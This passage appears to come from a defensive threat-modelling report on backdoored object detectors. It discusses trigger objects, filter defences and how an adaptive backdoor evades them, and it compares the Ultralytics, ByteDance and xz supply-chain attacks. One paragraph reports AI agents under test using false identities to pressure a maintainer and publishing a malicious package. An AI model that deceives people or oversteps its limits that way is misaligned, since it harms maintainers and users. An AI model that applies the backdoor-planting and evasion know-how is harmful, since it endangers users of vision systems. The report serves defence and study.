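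The backdoor also activated falsely in an average of 0.5% to 3.9% of frames where the umbrella was outside the intended position, depending on the detector and the effect. In one video the rate reached 11%. *Phantom*, which also uses interactions between objects, reports that its attack works in physical scenes too.

#### A mug

*DETOUR* uses a mug as the trigger. Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug from many angles, pasted the pictures into ordinary photographs at different sizes and positions, and trained a detector on the result. To test the attack, they moved the pasted mug across each image in steps of 50 pixels. Averaged over all positions and six effects, the attack worked 91.4% of the time, compared with 20.5% for an older method that always trained with the trigger in one corner.

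The paper presents the attack as practical for the real world, but all of these figures come from edited images rather than footage of the mug in a real scene. Its measure for wrong labels also doesn't check whether the correct label has disappeared. The results are good evidence that a backdoor can work anywhere in a picture, but they don't show how well it works with shadows, a hand around the mug or a cheap camera.

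### Who supplies the trigger

A scenario needs a Placer, as the mushroom case did, if only someone with inside knowledge would place the trigger. The Placer also needs a motive. In a surveillance scenario, the Placer may also be the person who benefits, such as a thief who wears the trigger T-shirt into a warehouse. A trainer could tell several thieves what the trigger is, for a fee.

An everyday trigger needs no Placer. A detector that misses people under umbrellas will start to fail on the first rainy day, whether or not the attacker is watching. This would suit Ruth, who doesn't need a particular victim, but not someone hired to harm one person.

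The attacker also loses control over who sees the failure. In Zhao and colleagues' training set, 1,779 of the 118,287 photographs (1.5%) showed people under umbrellas in the required position. If a client's test photographs were similar, seven or eight in every 500 would contain the trigger. The failures would hardly change the overall score, since mAP fell by at most 0.9 points in the experiment. But a tester who checked individual mistakes might find several people labelled as stop signs.

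After launch, a camera that processed 1,000 such pictures a day would capture the trigger about 15 times daily. If a trigger appeared in one picture in 100,000, the same camera would capture it about once every 100 days.

People might still not suspect sabotage. An umbrella often hides part of a person, so an engineer who noticed that the detector missed people with umbrellas would probably blame a lack of rainy photographs in the training data. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if the detector labelled a person as a stop sign.

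Some objects, such as mugs, fall between these two cases. If any mug sets off a backdoor, it will go off in every office kitchen. If only one design does, the scenario again needs a Placer to bring the right mug. Unless other mugs have been tested, the writer has to guess which is true.

### Controls after release

A client can rarely keep a trigger away from the camera, but it can examine the picture before acting on it, compare the result with another source, and limit the damage after a failure.

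#### Filtering the input

Compressing every picture is an easy way to try to destroy a trigger. When Dunnett and colleagues tried JPEG compression on two detectors, no setting greatly weakened the attack without also harming ordinary performance. At the most favourable setting, the wrong-label attack still worked more than 60% of the time.

A more elaborate filter called TRACE, from Zhang and colleagues, needs only the detector's outputs. It runs two kinds of test on each picture:

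- It faintly blends in different backgrounds and watches the detector's confidence in each object. Confidence in a real object usually varies with its surroundings, while confidence in an object that a trigger has invented stays unusually steady.
- It pastes a familiar object, such as a stop sign, at many points in the picture. If a hidden trigger makes things vanish, confidence in the pasted sign drops near the trigger. When the sign covers the trigger, missing objects may reappear.

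Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on 42 backdoored detectors and seven attacks, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter averaged between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the detector and dataset, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 for an earlier filter, Detector Cleanse. Zhang's filter scored lower, from 0.72 to 0.83, on a backdoor that activates when two natural objects appear together.

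The filter's developers claim that it resists attackers who know about it, but their own figures only partly support this. In one test, the attacker trained a vanishing-object backdoor to evade the filter. The filter's AUC fell to 0.58, which is close to guessing, while the attack still worked 75% of the time. Putting more weight on evasion made the attack less reliable.

The filter is also slow. The recommended settings require about 80 extra runs of the detector per picture, or 2,400 a second for a car's camera at 30 frames per second. The delay would matter less in a mushroom app. False alarms are a problem for both. If a filter wrongly flagged only 1% of clean pictures and the trigger appeared in one picture in 100,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

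Zhao and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse on 30 pictures with their umbrella trigger. It flagged five when the backdoor changed the label and one when the backdoor made the object detector miss the person. They did not test TRACE.

#### A second opinion

The client could run a second detector from a different trainer and call a mushroom edible only if both detectors do. None of these papers measures the benefit, so we have to estimate it. Suppose the backdoored detector always calls a marked death cap edible, and a clean one makes the same mistake one time in ten. Requiring agreement would cut the chance of a dangerous answer from 100% to 10%. Users would also get more "don't know" answers for edible mushrooms.

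A second detector helps only if it doesn't share the backdoor. Detectors from two different trainers may still share it if both trainers started from the same public model or bought labels from the same firm. For a car, a map of stop sign locations is a useful second source because it doesn't depend on a camera.

#### Logs and incident reports

There also seem to be no published measurements of how well logging, incident reporting and withdrawal defend against backdoors, though the reasons for having them are fairly simple. An investigator needs the original picture, the detector's output and the model version. Keeping every picture is expensive and intrudes on users' privacy, so a client might save only surprising cases, such as those where two detectors disagree.

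Vanished objects need a special rule, because a system that saves a picture only when it detects something will have no record of a person it missed. In video, the client can look for an object that disappears for a few frames and then returns. A car can save the picture when its map shows a stop sign that its detector missed.

Users and staff also need an easy way to report mistakes, and someone has to compare the reports. One missed stop sign looks like an ordinary error, but five cars missing the same sign in a week suggests that something is on it. Similarly, a series of failures on rainy days might lead someone to suspect the umbrellas. The attack on the End User would probably produce only one report, so the client should save that photograph even if the mistake looks ordinary.

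#### Withdrawing the model

A client that suspects a backdoor has to be able to stop using the model quickly. This is easy if the model runs on the client's own servers. If it runs on users' phones, some phones may be offline or never install updates, so the app could name edible species only if it has recently checked that its model is still approved.

The client also needs a fallback when it withdraws a model. Going back to the previous version may not help if the same trainer made it, because it could contain the same backdoor. A mushroom app could continue as a photo guide that gives no advice on eating, and a car could hand control back to the driver or rely on its map for stop signs. Withdrawing the model after someone has been harmed can still protect later victims. If the client has kept the pictures, it can search them for the trigger and warn anyone who received a wrong answer.

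## Real supply-chain incidents set out by role and date

Ruth, BadMushroom and the Placer are invented, so their timelines can show only what might happen. For comparison, the table lists three real incidents that became public in 2024, arranged by role and access like the fictional cases.

| | Ultralytics | ByteDance | xz Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the attacker or accused | Outsider | Intern | Trusted co-maintainer, probably under a false name |
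| Access | A flaw in the automated build, then an old access token | A place on a team that trained models | The right to change the code and publish releases |
| Target | Code of a vision library | Training of a company's model | Code of a compression program |
| Time from release to discovery | About 3 hours to the first report | Unclear | 33 days |
| Who noticed | Google's abuse detection, then users | Unclear | A developer investigating slow logins |

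### Ultralytics: four malicious versions in four days

Ultralytics publishes software for training and running YOLO detectors, the family that includes the mushroom app's YOLOv7. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) puts the software's downloads at 61 million. Users can install it from PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software.

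On 4 December 2024, an attacker with no role in the Ultralytics project proposed two changes on GitHub, where the project keeps its source code. The attacker used these proposals to exploit a flaw in the system that automatically builds each release, which let them add code that nobody at Ultralytics had approved.

According to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version of Ultralytics appeared on PyPI at 20:51 UTC. It made users' computers mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. Just under three hours later, a user reported that Google Colab, an online service for running code, had blocked their account for mining. Early the next morning, one user noticed that the PyPI version didn't match the source code on GitHub, and another found their processor running at 100%. The version stayed on PyPI until 09:15, a little over 12 hours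 after it appeared.

The replacement Ultralytics release, meant to fix the problem, also contained malicious code and was available for an hour. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* points out the danger to users who updated and assumed they were safe. Two clean versions followed, but on 7 December the attacker published two more malicious ones directly to PyPI. Security researcher Adnan Khan warned about them at 04:00, and they stayed up for another six hours.

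Schulz and colleagues left open whether the attacker had stolen an access token (a password for software) or taken over the founder's account. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), which draws on the catalogue's records, attributes the second round to a token that the project had never revoked and probably no longer needed. The second round was easy to recognise from the records because the new versions had no matching activity in the source code and no signed statement of how they were built.

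Khan had reported a similar flaw to Ultralytics in August. The project fixed it the same day, but an update ten days later reintroduced it. Neither Ruth's timeline nor BadMushroom's has a step in which the defender fixes a flaw and then reintroduces it.

Automated systems picked up the new versions quickly. The third malicious version sent the attacker data about each computer that ran it, and the first report from a Linux machine arrived 51 seconds after publication. Of the first 50 Linux runs on record, 44 came from GitHub's automated build service, so probably no one was watching most of them. A client that waited a week before installing any new release would have avoided all four versions.

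Schulz and colleagues concluded that the attacker had edited only the library's code, and that some scanners had been wrong to flag Ultralytics models as malicious. One of the edited files loads YOLO models. The same access would probably have let the attacker change what users' detectors reported, but mining paid immediately and didn't require anyone to place a trigger.

### ByteDance: an accusation and many rumours

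The ByteDance case resembles Ruth's most closely because the accused worked inside the organisation that trained the model. It is also the hardest of the three to establish.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed the intern in August 2024. It confirmed this publicly on 19 October, after speculation on Chinese social media that Chen describes as widespread in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company accused the intern of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but said this had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. These findings come from the intern's employer rather than a court.

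The more colourful details are rumours. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* lists online claims that the intern resented how the team shared its resources, used malicious code connected with the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. TechNode (2024) reports another claim, that the incident affected more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called the loss reports exaggerated but gave no figure of its own. Even so, the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) states $10 million in damages as a fact.

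Ruth also has a grievance, but the rumoured one does not confirm that her motive is realistic. People who spread a story about sabotage also look for a motive, and resentment over resources is an easy one to supply.

Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that one of ByteDance's engineering teams had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If this is right, even engineers with full access to the training system couldn't easily tell who was responsible. A client that receives only the finished model would have far less evidence to work with.

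The alleged sabotage disrupted the training, which gave colleagues a reason to investigate, whereas Ruth needs the training to finish normally and produce a detector with good scores. The case supports the assumption that a junior insider can interfere with training, but not that an insider can do so and still get the model through an acceptance test.

Most of the other insider cases in the TrojAI programme's final report concern alleged theft. Reese and colleagues mention former Tesla engineers accused of taking driver-assistance code to a new employer, and an engineer whom Yahoo sued over source code. These cases show that insiders abuse their access, but they are weaker evidence that insiders tamper with models, because planting a backdoor requires permission to change something, not just the read access needed to copy a file.

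### xz Utils: two years of useful work

xz Utils compresses files and is part of many Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after it as an unpaid hobby. The table follows *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the events from public messages and code records.

| Date | Actor | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | "Jia Tan" | Sends the project a harmless improvement, the first of many |
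| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" | Complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand over the project |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin | Writes that Jia Tan is practically a co-maintainer already |
| By 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan | Can change the code directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan | Publishes a release, and has Google's automated testing service send its bug reports to Jia Tan |
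| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan | Hides malicious code in test files and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| 4–9 March 2024 | Jia Tan | Responds to errors in automated checks with a misleading fix, then publishes version 5.6.1 |
| 25–28 March 2024 | "Hans Jansen" and Jia Tan | Ask the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu to adopt the new version |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer | Discovers the backdoor and warns the distributions privately |

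The backdoor affected the program that lets people log in to a Linux computer remotely. The attacker could run anything on the machine by sending a hidden command at the start of a login. Like one in a vision model, the backdoor had a trigger that ordinary users would never produce.

Freund found the xz backdoor by chance. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he describes noticing that logins used too much processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the tampered version instead of 0.3. By then the code had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported soon afterwards that nobody seemed to have exploited it yet.

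The public record includes the messages, code changes and release dates, but it doesn't establish who was behind "Jia Tan" or whether it was one person. BTW Media considers it a well-supported inference that the complaining accounts were fake. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. An analyst writing a persona for Jia Tan could therefore base the skills and access on evidence, but would have to guess the motive.

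### When the attacker is an AI agent

Whoever wrote the messages that wore Collin down used false identities. In 2026, AI agents under test also used false identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, and agents under test published a malicious software package. These events add two roles, the agent and the people who set its task and limits.

A persona's skills and access still apply to an agent. An analyst can list what it can do, which accounts it can use and whether it can publish anything outside the test. Motive fits much less well. Ruth wants to embarrass a client that hasn't paid, whereas an agent may take a harmful step just because it helps complete its assigned task. It is more useful to ask what the task is, which shortcuts would count as success, and who would see the agent take one. Interviewing staff about grievances doesn't help with this.

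An agent also changes how much effort some steps take. Jia Tan needed more than two years to earn enough trust, a delay that probably put off less patient attackers. An agent could run several false contributor accounts at once without getting bored, though maintainers would still take time to trust them.

### How the real timelines compare with the invented ones

BadMushroom could show a visitor a clean set of images and train on a poisoned one. Jia Tan did something very similar with the xz backdoor. Part of it appeared only in the packaged release, so a person who read the public source code carefully would not have found that part. The rest was in test files, where strange-looking data is normal. Malicious files would be similarly hard to notice in a training set, which contains thousands of files that few people ever open. The first malicious Ultralytics versions also differed from the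 public source, and a user noticed within nine hours by comparing the two.

Collin (Larhzu on GitHub) states on the project's website that Jia Tan created and signed both tampered releases. A valid signature therefore gave no protection against Jia Tan, just as it would give none against Ruth. The founder of a security company told Duo that an attack by "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish" is very hard to deal with.

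Three steps in the real cases are missing from the invented ones, and a client could usefully add them to a timeline:

- **Explaining away a warning.** Automated checks on xz found errors nine days after the release, but the person who explained them was the attacker. If the MushroomAI Manager had asked about the low precision for *Russula delica*, BadMushroom would have supplied the answer. Someone outside the training firm should investigate an odd test result.
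- **The tampered repair.** Both Ultralytics and xz issued a second bad version that users could take for a fix.
- **Pressure to adopt.** False supporters urged Collin to share control, and later urged Debian to update. A trainer wouldn't need to invent supporters, but could press a client to launch before it had finished testing.

The clues that exposed the real attacks might not exist for a backdoored model. Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of processing power, and the xz code slowed down logins. A backdoor in a detector's weights doesn't change the number of calculations if the architecture is the same, so the detector runs at its usual speed with no extra load on the processor. The closest equivalent clue is a side effect on clean images, such as the extra false boxes in the mushroom experiment.

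Comparing versions is also harder for model weights, because the client that receives them has no readable source to check them against, whereas anybody can compare a software package with its public source code line by line.

Freund's next step would also be hard to repeat with an object detector. Once he suspected the compression software, he and others could extract the malicious code and begin working out what it did. An engineer who suspects a detector has to examine millions of weights, most of which contribute a little to many different outputs. Trigger inversion may recover something like the trigger, but it doesn't show who planted the backdoor or when.

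All three incidents were also detected, so they share the selection bias of the court records behind Irwin. Noisy attacks are easier to notice, so supply-chain attackers are probably less clumsy than these cases suggest. The xz attacker was far from clumsy, but was unlucky that Freund happened to investigate a half-second delay.

### What malicious model files have done

The known harmful files that attackers have put in public model repositories attack the computer that opens them. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery on Hugging Face, in early 2024, of more than 100 malicious models that used the pickle format to run hidden code. People were still finding such models there in early 2025, despite new safeguards. Reese and colleagues note that these malicious files did not rely on hidden triggers.

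Some attackers imitate the software around a model instead of attacking the model itself. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a component used in test versions of PyTorch, a popular library for training models. The standard installation program gave priority to the copy on PyPI. According to Smith and Ingram, the fake package sent the attacker user names, network addresses, system settings and files from users' home folders.

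Stealing system settings can be a first step towards tampering with a model, because the settings sometimes contain passwords. One branch of the traffic-sign attack tree begins with an outsider who has stolen a password. The third malicious Ultralytics version also collected system settings, so a training firm that installed it might have given a stranger the access that Ruth gets from her job. Nobody has reported that this happened.

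Researchers have demonstrated two other routes for an attack. Large image collections often consist of links to many websites, some of which expire. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired web address and replace the pictures there, so that anyone who later downloaded the collection would train on the replacements. Security researchers at Wiz found, and reported, weaknesses in the AI services of SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models. A client should therefore also consider attackers who buy old web addresses or are customers of the same cloud service, though no criminal is yet known to have attacked from either position.

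As a defence against insiders, Reese and colleagues point to computing environments that providers regularly wipe and rebuild, as Apple does in its private cloud service. This should remove malicious code left on a machine, but it would do little to stop Ruth, because her change leaves the machine as part of the finished detector.

### No confirmed backdoor from a trainer

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a hired trainer planting a backdoor in a vision model that a client then used. The best available evidence is the TrojAI report of January 2026, in which Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild, and that most public cases of model poisoning are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. The programme's scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated attack on a widely used system.

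Reese and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a guarantee of safety. The repository scans cover public models, but BadMushroom delivers a detector to one client, who has no reason to publish it, so the scans would never cover it. The scanners can also miss backdoors.

A survey of practitioners, such as the one by Grosse and colleagues, has the same problem, because nobody can report a backdoor that they have mistaken for an ordinary error. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they do discover. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August but didn't confirm the dismissal publicly until October, when rumours were already circulating. A small app company embarrassed by an attack through its supplier might never disclose it if there were no rumours to answer.

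A rough calculation with invented figures shows how strongly the lack of public cases suggests that backdoored models are rare. Suppose attackers use the trigger in half of all backdoored models, someone suspects sabotage rather than an ordinary mistake in 5% of those cases, investigators find proof in half of the suspected cases, and a quarter of the proven cases become public. The chance that any one backdoored model leads to a public case is then 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.3%. The chance of hearing of no cases would be about 94% if 20 such models were in use, and about 4% if 1,000 were.

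On these assumptions, the lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence against thousands of backdoored models and almost no evidence against a few dozen. It is also what one would expect if trainers never plant backdoors. Attackers have simpler ways to make money, as the Ultralytics case shows, and a trainer who is caught loses a business as well as a contract. A client can reasonably treat malicious trainers as rare, but can't calculate how rare they are from the public record.
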